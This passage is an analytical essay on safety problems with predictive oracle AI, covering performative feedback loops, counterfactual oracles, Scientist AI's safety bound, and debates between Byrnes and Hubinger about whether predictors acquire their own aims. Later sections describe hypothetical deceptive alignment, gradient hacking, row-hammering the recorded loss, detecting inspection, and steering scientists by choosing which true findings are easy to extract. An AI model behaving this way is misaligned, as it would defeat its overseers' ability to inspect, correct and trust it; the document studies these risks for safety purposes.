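The institute will probably train more than one learner, however. Suppose the first yields two markers, protein X and protein Y. Protein X really does rise before the disease, but protein Y is unrelated to it and only looked like a marker because of a freezer error. The institute announces both, hospitals begin screening for them, and ten years later the institute collects new blood samples and diagnoses to train a second learner.

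Doctors give people with high levels of X a preventive drug that cuts their risk by four-fifths. There is no drug for people with high Y, so doctors send them for regular scans. In the new population, 10 percent of people develop the disease whether their Y is high or low. Ordinary care catches half of these cases, and the scans catch nine-tenths.

| Group | Diagnosed in the first dataset | Diagnosed in the second dataset |
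| --- | --- | --- |
| High X | 30% | 6% |
| Normal X | 5% | 5% |
| High Y | 15% | 9% |
| Normal Y | 5% | 5% |

The second learner will correctly find that, in its data, X hardly matters and people with high Y are diagnosed almost twice as often as everyone else. If the scientists don't account for the screening, they will drop the true marker and keep the false one. New blood samples would normally have shown that Y was a false marker, but here the announcement itself produced the evidence for it. If hospitals then stop treating people with high X, the disease will return in that group, and a third learner will discover X again.

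A similar case arose with real patient data. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues in which people with asthma seemed to be at lower risk from pneumonia. These patients had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the prediction to treat them less, it would have taken away the care that made the prediction true.

The institute can repair much of this damage by recording who was screened or treated, then estimating how each patient would have fared otherwise. Retraining isn't always harmful, either. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how misleading a sample can be when both the sample and the wider population react to predictions. In the worst case, the sample seems to confirm the prediction while the population contradicts it. The paper finds a basic trade-off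 between changing the world and learning from it, but it also shows that retraining on the affected samples can tighten those limits.

So far the loop has produced errors, but no steering. The first learner gains nothing from what happened to X and Y, and the second is trained from scratch on a dataset that is already fixed, like the first. Even if the institute kept the old weights and continued training, gradient descent would only fit them to the new records. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining of this kind can settle on a self-consistent prediction, but which one depends on the starting point, not on which would score best. The founder's oracle, correcting itself from 0.4 down to 0.1, is an example. Her company still suffers, but nothing selected that outcome for its effects.

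The institute could introduce such selection without meaning to. Suppose it trains twenty models, announces each model's best marker in a different group of hospitals, and waits ten years. If it then keeps the models that best predicted the new diagnoses in their own hospitals and builds the next generation from them, it is doing population-based training with a ten-year interval.

Suppose one model relied on X and another on Y. The X model gave people with high levels of X a 30 percent chance of disease, but because of the drug only 6 percent were diagnosed, so its average loss in that group was 0.41. The Y model predicted 15 percent for people with high levels of Y, and 9 percent were diagnosed, for a loss of 0.32. If the two models did equally well on everyone else, the institute would keep the Y model. Over many generations, this procedure would favor markers that lead to more testing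 over markers that lead to effective treatment. This would be steering, because markers would survive as a result of their effects on hospitals.

How much this would matter in practice depends on how often selection happens. Selecting among twenty models once a decade creates very weak selection pressure, and the institute would have plenty of time to notice a problem. A company that retrains its market forecasting models every night and keeps whichever did best could go through thousands of rounds in the same decade.

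Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of selection for their Scientist AI. Their definition of consequence-invariant training requires a fixed dataset and also requires that the results of using one predictor never affect the choice of the next. The institute could follow that rule and still reject a marker that failed in hospitals, but it couldn't choose which model to build on based on how well each one's announcements had turned out.

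### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

If people want an oracle to keep learning from new events, they need another way to avoid rewarding it for its influence. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose scoring it only on answers that nobody sees. They call this design a counterfactual oracle.

Each time someone asks a question, a random draw decides what happens to the answer. Usually people shut the oracle down, give it no reward, and then read what it wrote. Occasionally the answer goes to an automatic system instead, and no human ever sees it. The system waits for the event, compares it with the answer, and gives a score:

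reward = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 if people read it, F is what actually happened, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a rule that rewards accuracy, such as −(F − o)². Manipulating readers can't raise the reward, because the reward is zero whenever people read the answer. The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

This works only if the staff are disciplined. When the draw hides an answer, they must not put the same question to a second oracle and read its reply, because the first oracle's score would then depend on a world that the second has influenced. They also have to let the event happen, since an oracle can learn whether a treatment works only if someone tries the treatment in the hidden cases.

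Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned fixed amounts between 0 and 25. When people did see it, a company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the prediction. The oracle learned to predict the unseen cases perfectly, but its predictions were wrong whenever anyone read them. It predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6 if nobody had seen the prediction, but people saw it and the company earned 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

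Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world, one in which nobody reads its answer. Whoever reads the answer knows that this premise is false, and knew it when asking the question. Suppose the founder would have a 40 percent chance if she heard nothing. The oracle predicts 40 percent, she and her investors react, and her chance falls to 31 percent.

The objection is strong for the founder but weaker for the hospital. A doctor deciding whether to give the preventive drug wants to know what would happen to the patient without it. The 30 percent risk for people with high X is the useful number, and that estimate isn't wrong just because the drug later lowers the risk to 6 percent.

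The institute's original records have the property that a counterfactual oracle needs, because nobody had heard of X or Y when doctors made those diagnoses. To preserve this property in the second round, the institute could choose some hospitals at random, withhold the markers from them, and train only on their records. Protein Y would then correctly appear useless. But patients with high X in those hospitals would go without a drug that works, and the institute could hardly keep the markers secret from their doctors for ten years.

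### Making predictors compete

People often want a prediction to help them choose between actions. Asking what would happen under each action removes much of the problem, because the prediction then affects the outcome mainly through which action they choose, but it also creates a new temptation.

Hudson explains the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to two medical treatments. Treatment A cures 50 percent of patients and B cures 25 percent. A predictor gives a cure rate for each, the hospital picks the treatment with the higher rate, and the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the predictor is honest, the hospital picks A and the average score is −0.69. If it claims that A cures only 20 percent, the hospital picks B, whose results are easier to predict because they are less evenly split, and the average score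 rises to −0.56. Nobody discovers the lie because no patient gets A. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the hospital always picks the treatment that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single predictor.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and pay each one only for beating the others:

score = own accuracy score − average accuracy score of the others

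A predictor now gains nothing by making the world easier to predict, since its rivals benefit equally and the gain cancels. The hospital uses the most optimistic prediction it receives for each treatment. If one predictor lies about A and the other is honest, the hospital still picks A. The liar scores −0.92 for accuracy and the honest predictor scores −0.69, so the liar loses 0.22 and its rival gains 0.22. If both lie, either can gain 0.22 by telling the truth.

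In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained predictors whose answers influenced a simulated decision-maker. Without the competitive score, the predictors became better at predicting whatever the decision-maker chose and worse at predicting everything else, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Accuracy and results both kept improving when the competitive score was used. Competition between two slightly different versions of a predictor also removed manipulation it had learned, faster than ordinary training in which the predictor had no influence.

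Hudson's proofs assume that all the predictors have access to the same true probabilities, but real predictors won't. For example, a predictor that always answers fifty-fifty gets the same score whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from a rival's score doesn't change the rival's incentives, so the rival again scores higher when the world is more predictable.

The same weakness would limit how much competition among the institute's twenty models could help. The institute could have every model predict every hospital and score them against each other, so that no model would score better merely by making its own hospitals easy to predict. But in the hospitals that scan people with high Y, a model that relies on Y would still outscore models that have never detected it.

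The founder's problem also remains. Competition can make predictors indifferent between announcing 0.1 and 0.9, but one of them must still announce a prediction.

### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig proposes that the oracle should report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it nothing to decide.

If the oracle had to report a set containing the probability that results from announcing that set, it would still have to choose which set to report. The set containing only 0.1 meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 0.9. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but gives the founder no information.

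Heitzig therefore asks for more. The founder might hear a range and then act on only part of it, for example by taking the lower half seriously. The report should hold up whichever part she acts on, and it shouldn't include any value that no such reading would bring about. If f(D) is the probability of success when people act on the set D, the report C must satisfy

C = { f(D) : D is any part of C, including the empty set }

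The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set with this property exists, and the oracle reports it. If the answer doesn't affect the outcome, the set shrinks to a single ordinary probability.

The oracle can build the set starting from the empty set, which corresponds to giving no answer. In Heitzig's example, the founder has a 0.4 chance if she hears no answer, so the oracle adds 0.4. If she acts on 0.4, her chance becomes 0.31, so the oracle adds that too. Acting on 0.31 alone gives 0.23, and acting on 0.31 and 0.4 together gives 0.27. The oracle continues until no part of the set produces a new value. The final set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40.

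This removes the oracle's discretion, but it isn't neutral between the founder's possible futures. The set leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the process began at 0.4, below the precarious point at 0.8, and could only drift downward. Heitzig offers another version that starts with all three self-consistent answers. It gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90, which doesn't favor any of them but is too wide to help much when someone is deciding whether to quit her job. People would have to choose between the two versions in advance. That is still a choice about the world, but they can make it openly and apply it to every question.

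Heitzig suggests using the rule in Scientist AI to choose between self-consistent answers. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to a separate program that follows written, auditable criteria, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm. A fixed mathematical rule would be easier to audit than a forecast of harm.

An oracle that accounts for how people react to its answers would be harder to supply with data, because it has to estimate what people would do after every answer it might give, but only the answer it gives has a result that anyone can check. A system that makes those estimates well has also learned how people respond to what it tells them, which is the knowledge that designs like STEM AI try to keep out. The blood model has never seen a doctor react to anything, so someone would have to build the ability to predict reactions separately.

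## Whether training could give the learner aims of its own

People can build steering into a learner by accident, as the institute would if it kept whichever models' announcements had turned out best. No model in that example wants anything. A learner that steered people deliberately would have to meet four further requirements:

1. An aim about the outside world. Some part of the network would have to favor one state of the world over another, such as more money for AI research. Favoring accurate predictions would not be enough.
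2. Knowledge that people will read its internals, and some idea of how.
3. A way to shape what they find there, even though gradient descent sets the weights.
4. A forecast of how readers will respond, so that it can tell which finding would serve its aim.

If a learner has a 1 in 10 chance of meeting each requirement once it has met the ones before it, its chance of meeting all four is 1 in 10,000. But knowing about readers and forecasting their behavior draw on the same knowledge of people. A learner trained on most of the internet might well be able to do both, which would raise its chance of meeting all four to 1 in 100.

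Such a learner's training data includes text about sparse autoencoders, microscope AI and how scientists react to surprising results. The data can't describe tools invented after training ends, so the learner would have to prepare a finding that almost any tool would pick up. The blood model, which was trained only on measurements and diagnoses, is far from meeting either requirement.

Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which language models detected that someone was testing them and adjusted their behavior. Those models talk to people, unlike a sealed predictor. The studies suggest that a model can pick up this kind of knowledge, but not that a sealed predictor would have any use for it.

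### Byrnes and Hubinger on postdictive training

Researchers disagree most about whether a pure predictor would have an aim at all. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes calls training like the blood model's "postdictive," because each answer already exists when the learner guesses it. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned by guessing the next word of texts that people had probably written years before, so no guess could change the word. A train passenger who predicts an early arrival and rethinks the prediction when the train is late learns differently. The outcome was still open when the passenger guessed, so the passenger could have tried to make the guess come true.

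Postdictive training loses this protection if people read the learner while it is still learning. Byrnes imagines a learner that follows share prices while people secretly watch its expectations. They buy shares when it keeps expecting the price to rise, which pushes the price up, but they do nothing when it expects a fall, so those expectations often turn out to be wrong. The learner gradually stops expecting falls, even though it has no aim and doesn't know that anyone is watching. One of Byrnes's remedies is to switch off learning for good before anyone looks inside, as the institute does.

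Every computation affects the outside world, if only by warming the room. Byrnes's main argument is about whether any step of a learner's processing is more likely to happen *because of* such effects. If so, he calls the processing "4th-wall-breaking," like an actor who turns to address the audience. A robot that learns from rewards breaks the fourth wall because it repeats movements that worked out well in the real world. A learner's processing is not 4th-wall-breaking if every step would happen for the same reasons in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean.

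By this standard, an inner optimizer can be harmless. A network might try several ways of analyzing a blood sample and use the most promising one. Training would reward that, and Byrnes expects it to happen. If the network's measure of "promising" is slightly off, it will predict badly for some unusual donors, but that doesn't make it dangerous. Byrnes would therefore try to rule out attention to real-world effects, whereas Hubinger's version of microscope AI rules out all optimization.

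Byrnes thinks that training does not push a predictor to develop this attention. Gradient descent builds an ability in small steps, and each step has to improve the score. A blood model that began to take slight account of how its processing would affect the institute would not predict diagnoses any better. Byrnes calls this a low-confidence hunch. He also admits that the barrier isn't perfect, since some people who believe they live in a simulation may try to influence whoever is running it.

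Hubinger replied in the comments that a network may try to change the world even if training never selected it for doing so. He worried about deceptive alignment, in which a network with a goal of its own performs well in training because this helps it pursue the goal later. He expected this to happen mainly because such networks may be simple. If one of the simplest networks that predict well has a goal, gradient descent could find that network without rewarding the goal.

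Byrnes answered that a weight can have two explanations at once. It may be 1.2345 because the best-scoring network has that value there, and also because it is part of a plan to exploit a flaw in the computer's memory chips. If the chips had been different, the weight would have been different. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that this undermines the argument from rewards, because if simplicity can explain why a network attends to the outside world, the lack of a reward for doing so no longer shows that it won't.

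Byrnes and Hubinger disagree about whether the ability to plan adds anything to a predictor's complexity. Byrnes finds the argument from simplicity very plausible for a robot that manufactures widgets. The robot has to negotiate with suppliers and repair itself, so its network must contain a planner. The simplest such network might give the planner a trivial goal, such as turning every pixel of its camera image white, and the planner would make widgets as a means to that goal. But a postdictive learner's task doesn't require plans for acting in the world, so Byrnes expects that a network without a planner would be simpler and would predict just as well. He then raises the possible objection that planning may not be a separate part of the network, but may come automatically with the ability to model the world and search through strategies. Hubinger replies that this is basically his own objection.

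An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose that describing a network's model of the world and its method of search takes 1,100 units, whatever it uses them for. Specifying a search for accurate predictions takes 10 more. Specifying a search for ways to achieve some trivial goal takes only 5 more, but the search must also be adapted to real-world plans. If that adaptation takes 50 units, the plain predictor is simpler by 45, and if it takes 1 unit, the planner is simpler by 4. Even then, the planner would have to keep working out that predicting well serves its goal, which takes computation that the plain predictor can use for the prediction.

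Byrnes's argument is stronger for the blood model, since predicting a diagnosis from proteins doesn't involve planning. Hubinger's is stronger for a learner trained on text, which has to predict what people write about their plans. Another commenter pointed out that an advanced learner of this kind would need to understand security exploits to predict articles about them. Byrnes answered that a learner could model all this without treating its own processing as part of the universe. Neither Byrnes nor Hubinger had an experiment that could measure how big a step it is for a learner to go from understanding other people's plans to making its own.

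### Agents inside the hypotheses

A learner might also contain an aim because it models someone who has one. Byrnes imagined a learner whose world model includes a person who suspects they live in a simulation and wants to break out. If the learner works through that person's reasoning step by step, it may carry out the escape attempt on its own hardware. Byrnes was mildly optimistic that a capable system could learn not to emulate hostile reasoning in such detail, much as it would have to learn to handle hostile people.

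Paul Christiano, one of the authors of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge," had taken a similar idea to its theoretical limit. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument. The Solomonoff prior is an idealized way of predicting any sequence of symbols, such as the readings from an instrument. It considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight:

P(sequence) = sum of 2^(−length of program in bits), over all programs that print the sequence

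Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program 10 bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. To predict what follows 0101, we compare the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with the total for those that print 01011. A program's running time does not affect its weight in the prior.

Suppose we use the learner to predict what someone will type next. One program might simulate the person and the room, and another might simulate our whole universe from the beginning. The second takes vastly more computing, but it could be shorter because the universe's starting conditions may be simpler than a description of one room. A third program might simulate a different universe, in which intelligent beings have evolved and are simulating ours. If their universe is simple enough, that program could be among the shortest.

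Xu estimates that a universe capable of producing such beings might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe. The rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit into as few as 6 bytes in one specialized programming language. Xu guesses that describing the particular situation in which someone relies on the prior for an important decision takes about a million bytes. The beings would have a reason to predict our world accurately for a long time, so that their program kept its weight, and then to give a false prediction when it would affect a decision they cared about.

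Xu argues that a program whose predictions are honest at first and deceptive later need not be longer than one whose predictions are always honest, because the beings it simulates come up with the deception themselves and nobody has to write it into the program. These beings would still have to use enormous amounts of computing on other universes and guess which part of their own universe the program prints. They could not check that guess against anything they observe.

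In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the argument somewhat more seriously than before. A predictor using the Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that it is a computer inside the world it is predicting, so it may need to explain why it is attached to a robot instead of floating in a dust cloud. A universe full of beings who care about decision-makers would provide an explanation. But Wyeth notes that this universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, have a great deal of computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Such explanations also lose weight as time passes without any interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

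No real learner is close to this ideal. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, because that would mean running every possible program, including those that never stop. If the blood model has a million weights, it does roughly a million multiplications per donor, which is far too few to simulate one living cell in detail, let alone a civilization. Training also searches only among networks of a fixed size that give an answer quickly.

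That is a good reason to set aside Christiano's version for present-day learners, but similar problems could arise without the Solomonoff prior. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument works without the prior. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter proposed a practical version of the prior that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. This version's total error can exceed that of any good program it considers by only a limited amount. Another commenter replied that the program it ends up relying on might be a learner with its own goals, which could wait for the right moment to make a false prediction.

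A limit on total error would not prevent that. Suppose the limit is 1,000 bits. Assigning a probability of 1 in 1,000 to what actually happens adds about 10 bits of error, so the learner could make about 100 confident false predictions before it reached the limit, and it might need only one. This is Hubinger's worry about inner optimizers, and it does not depend on there being other universes.

### Whether a learner could influence its own updates

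To influence its readers, even a learner with an aim and a good understanding of them would need some control over what they find. A postdictive learner takes no actions and its data are fixed, so to gain that control it would have to affect its weight updates through its processing.

A learner might tamper with the computer it runs on. In an attack called row-hammering, a program reads certain memory cells over and over until electrical interference changes nearby ones. If a network's processing happened to do this and changed the number that records its loss, Byrnes explains, ordinary gradient descent would not build on the accident. The training program calculates the gradient from the formula for the loss the network should have, not from the altered number. Since the formula doesn't include row-hammering, the gradient doesn't reflect its effect, and the next update is as likely to weaken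 the behavior as to strengthen it.

Methods that try out different networks and keep those with the lowest recorded loss lack this protection, because they would favor a network whose recorded loss was falsely low. The institute could therefore train its twenty models with gradient descent and still lose some of the protection by choosing the best one by its recorded score. Recalculating the scores on another computer would be an easy precaution.

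A learner might also try to make changes to its aim costly, an idea that AI safety researchers discuss under the name "gradient hacking." Suppose its aim depends on one weight, w, with a current value of w₀. The learner could arrange to predict worse whenever w changes:

loss = ordinary loss + k(w − w₀)²

Gradient descent would then pull w back to w₀ after any small disturbance. But k, the strength of the penalty, also depends on weights that gradient descent can change. If k is 2 and w drifts by 0.1, the gradient for w is 0.4 and the gradient for k is 0.01. With a step size of 0.01, w moves back by 0.004 and k falls by 0.0001. k falls whichever way w drifts, and nothing in the formula raises it again. To keep the penalty in place, the learner would need a second mechanism to protect k, and then a third to protect the second.

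The example also leaves out the hardest part, which is how the learner could build the penalty. It would need to know which of its weights encode its aim and how gradient descent will change the others. Gradient descent wouldn't preserve a mechanism that had no effect on predictions, and many training programs also shrink weights slightly at every step, which would gradually erase it. An aim is much more likely to survive if it uses machinery that also improves predictions, because gradient descent then preserves that machinery without the learner having to influence its training.

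The learner might instead change its activations while people are inspecting it. But recording activations doesn't affect the computation, so if the scientists run an old donor's measurements through the frozen network and copy the activations, the network gets no signal that this isn't training. A capable learner could in principle detect a more active test, such as altering a feature to see whether the prediction changes. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found language models can recognize noise that researchers add to their activations.

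### How Scientist AI tries to prevent aims

Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to be a predictor that is unlikely to develop aims of its own. It answers questions, so it is closer to an oracle than to a microscope. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities we would get by considering many possible explanations of the world and weighting each by how simple it is and how well it accounts for the data.

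The data have to be contextualized, meaning that each record is labeled as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records only that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward enters the data as something its website stated in 2025. The predictor has to estimate separately the probability that the claim is true.

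Contextualizing the training data should make the predictor less likely to copy human goals. Bengio and colleagues think a network trained to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. In contextualized data, a person's plea for their life is evidence about that person, and the predictor has to explain the plea instead of continuing in the same voice. The paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method.

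In the institute's data, protein levels would be factual observations and diagnoses would be communication acts, since a diagnosis is what a doctor wrote down. The predictor could then account for doctors' mistakes. The labels wouldn't reveal the broken freezer, because the laboratory did measure those protein levels.

The training must also be consequence-invariant, which means it can't reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions. Bengio and colleagues also define this mathematically, using symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely beforehand and differ only in that their outcomes are swapped, training must treat a predictor the same way as a mirror-image predictor whose predictions are swapped to match.

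In one of their examples, a counter moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. The predictor announces the chance of a step to the right, and any announcement between 25 and 75 percent becomes the real chance, so a predictor could use its announcements to steer the counter. But a predictor with the required symmetry that announces a 60 percent chance of moving right at position 3 must announce a 60 percent chance of moving left at −3. It can't steer the counter to position 5 from everywhere, because that would require favoring a step to the right at both 3 and −3.

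Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor could still guide the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image, and that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. The real world may not offer many useful ones, since outcomes like health and illness are not mirror images. The requirement applies to the training process, so an imperfectly trained predictor may still lack the symmetry.

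Scientist AI's target raises a version of Christiano's worry because it also favors explanations with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues reply that an honest predictor could assign high probability to the existence of a malicious agent without being one. If an explanation involving such an agent came to dominate, people could find it by querying the predictor for its explanation of the data. The predictor would also assign a higher probability to harm from the agent, which would make the system release answers less readily. They are more concerned about a network that has not learned the honest target and underestimates harm in a coordinated way.

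### The safety bound

Scientist AI has a guardrail that checks each answer before anyone sees it. The predictor estimates how likely a specified harm is if the system releases the answer and how likely it is if the system withholds it. The guardrail converts each estimate to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the harm happens and the chance that it doesn't, and compares the two. If releasing the answer raised the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69. The system withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold.

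A dangerous predictor is one that would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than an acceptable amount over its whole period of use, despite the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

P(dangerous) is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step. The other two terms depend on sorting predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest share of untrained, randomly initialized predictors that is dangerous in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within any band.

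Suppose there are only two bands. Before training, 1 in 10 million predictors in the first is dangerous and 1 in a million in the second, so R_shell is 1 in a million. Suppose training can multiply these shares by at most 100. The dangerous share is then at most 1 in 100,000 in the first band and 1 in 10,000 in the second. If 20 percent of training runs are in the first band and 80 percent in the second, the overall probability is at most

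0.2 × 0.00001 + 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.000082

The bound simplifies this by treating every run as if it were in the worse band, which gives 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Other values give much less reassurance:

| R_shell | C_bad | Bound on P(dangerous) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10, which rules nothing out |

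The proof takes only a few lines. Showing that both numbers are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either one directly in practice.

### How plausible the assumptions are

The case for a small R_shell rests on the idea that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

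Errors in real networks are often far from independent. KataGo lost game after game because of a single flaw, its blindness to rings of stones. A guardrail might similarly have one flaw, such as treating flattery as harmless, that caused all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million had that flaw, R_shell would be at least 1 in a million, however unlikely 10,000 independent errors would be.

A more detailed version of the bound, in the paper's appendix, shows how sensitive the result is. In simplified form, the probability of danger within a band is at most

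e^(K − d × Ψ)

Here d is roughly the number of questions on which predictors can differ, and Ψ measures how strongly each one counts against a coordinated pattern of harm. K combines everything that favors such a pattern, including any accidental help from training. If d is 10,000, Ψ is 0.01 and K is 30, the bound is e^−70, or about 4 × 10^−31. If Ψ is 0.003 instead, the bound is e^0 = 1, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues warn that Ψ could shrink if the errors that matter for harm barely affect the training loss.

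Some harms might not need coordination. For example, a single wrong answer about whether a modified virus can spread between people could be catastrophic. The argument doesn't cover harms that one mistake could plausibly cause, or harms that come from honest ignorance.

The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. Hubinger's argument describes such an accident. If predictors with goals are unusually simple and gradient descent favors simple networks, training could make them much more common without any reward for what they do. If they are already common among accurate networks before training, the problem will appear in R_shell instead of C_bad. Consequence-invariance doesn't rule out either possibility.

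The claim that R_shell is small is also hard to check. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them reveals little about the low-loss bands where a useful predictor would be. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Researchers could reject the claim if they found many, but it might still be false if they found none, because the predictors they missed could be the best at avoiding detection.

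The argument also assumes that nobody chose the data to cause harm. If someone did, the honest answer given those data could be harmful, and better training would bring the predictor closer to it. Bengio and colleagues think such data would be difficult to select and very unlikely to arise by accident, but they don't analyze such attacks.

### Reading internals without the guardrail

The bound applies to answers that pass through a guardrail. Scientists who directly read a learner's internals bypass that guardrail. No system estimates the harm of showing them a particular feature, and none can withhold the feature.

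Part of the argument still applies when people read the learner's weights instead of its answers, because training on a fixed dataset doesn't reward the learner for readers' reactions to either. The proof would also work if danger were defined differently, for example as "a network that would mislead scientists who inspected it." But the institute would then need new values for both factors, and would have weaker reasons to expect them to be small.

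Bengio and colleagues define a predictor by the answers it gives to every question. Two networks with identical answers therefore count as the same predictor, even if only one contains a feature that misleads its readers. They also have the same training loss, so sorting predictors by loss can't separate them. The institute would have to apply the argument to the networks' weights instead.

Misleading the scientists might also take fewer errors. In the chatbot example, the guardrail has to fail thousands of times, and each failure is another chance for someone to notice. A single feature that made a harmless protein look important could send a research program in the wrong direction for years. But the scientists can test the protein in new patients before acting on the feature, a delay the chatbot's users don't get.

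Scientist AI's answers may not reveal everything it has learned. Its Explainer component proposes statements that might account for the data, and its predictor estimates how likely they are. People can inspect these statements, but Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could encode beliefs that no statement expresses, and that an inner optimizer in its weights might give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such an optimizer would have to make the many coordinated errors that their bound treats as rare. Scientists who examine a learner's internal representations for knowledge that nobody has put into words would be studying the ones that the Explainer can't describe.

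## How far selection and omission could steer people

Suppose the blood model acquired an aim, such as bringing more money into AI research, and could shape what the scientists find in it. People disagree about whether training would ever produce such a learner. Suppose also that everything the scientists extract is true, so every test on fresh blood confirms it. The learner could then steer them only by making some of its knowledge easy to extract and some hard, much as the minister's adviser mentioned the dam's jobs but not the flooded villages.

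### One true finding out of 64

Suppose the model has learned 64 disease markers, all real and equally useful to patients. The institute can afford to pursue only one, so it picks whichever the extraction tool ranks first. But the markers differ in their effects beyond patient care. A hospital could test for one with a cheap kit, while another would need an AI system to interpret it and would draw investment into AI.

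Information theory measures a choice by the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify it. Each question halves the possibilities, so picking out one marker takes

log₂ 64 = 6 bits

The learner can't communicate more than that through its choice of first place. How much it would achieve depends on how well it can forecast the effects of each marker.

Give each marker a score for how much it would really advance the learner's aim, and let the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner has only forecasts of these scores. Their correlation with the real scores is r, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for worthless ones. If the marker with the highest forecast comes out first, then

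expected gain = r × (expected highest of 64 draws from the bell curve) ≈ r × 2.34

The highest of 64 forecasts is typically 2.34 standard deviations above average, but the actual outcome is, on average, only a fraction r of that distance above average. With r = 0.1, the gain is 0.23 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is $10 million of investment in AI research, a learner that picks the option with the highest forecast brings in $2.3 million more, on average, than a random choice would. With perfect forecasts, it would bring in $23 million more.

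| Findings to choose from | Bits | Expected highest draw | Gain if r = 0.1 | Gain if r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.42 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 6 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 1.17 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3.25 | 0.32 | 1.62 |

Each additional finding to choose from adds less to the gain. Going from 64 findings to 1,024 increases the gain by about 40 percent, while raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles it.

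### Why bits don't measure power

The number of bits measures how many different messages are possible, but not what happens when someone receives one. A surgeon can learn whether to operate from a single bit. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move in Go that had become increasingly popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, singled it out as poor, and it soon vanished from professional play.

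A learner could also control all 6 bits and achieve nothing, either because its forecasts are worthless or because all 64 markers would lead to much the same outcome.

The figure of 2.34 standard deviations also depends on the bell curve, and it is too low when a few findings have extreme consequences. If 63 of the markers would bring AI research nothing and one would bring it $100 million, a random choice would bring in $1.6 million on average. A learner that could recognize the valuable marker would bring in the full $100 million, a gain of nearly 8 standard deviations from the same 6 bits. However, extreme consequences may also be the hardest to forecast.

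The 6-bit limit applies only if the institute ignores everything below first place. If the scientists respond to the order of the whole list, there are 64! possible orders, which amounts to 296 bits.

### How good the forecasts could be

A sealed learner must make its forecasts before training ends, without knowing who will read it, when, or with what tool. How much investment a marker attracts depends on which companies exist that year and whether a rival laboratory has already published. If the institute stores the learner for five years, its forecasts will be five years out of date.

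Not knowing the tool further weakens the learner's ability to steer people, because the learner also loses control over which marker ranks first. If the tool's ranking correlates at only 0.5 with the one the learner intended, the gain at r = 0.1 halves to 0.12. For the actual blood model, r would be close to zero.

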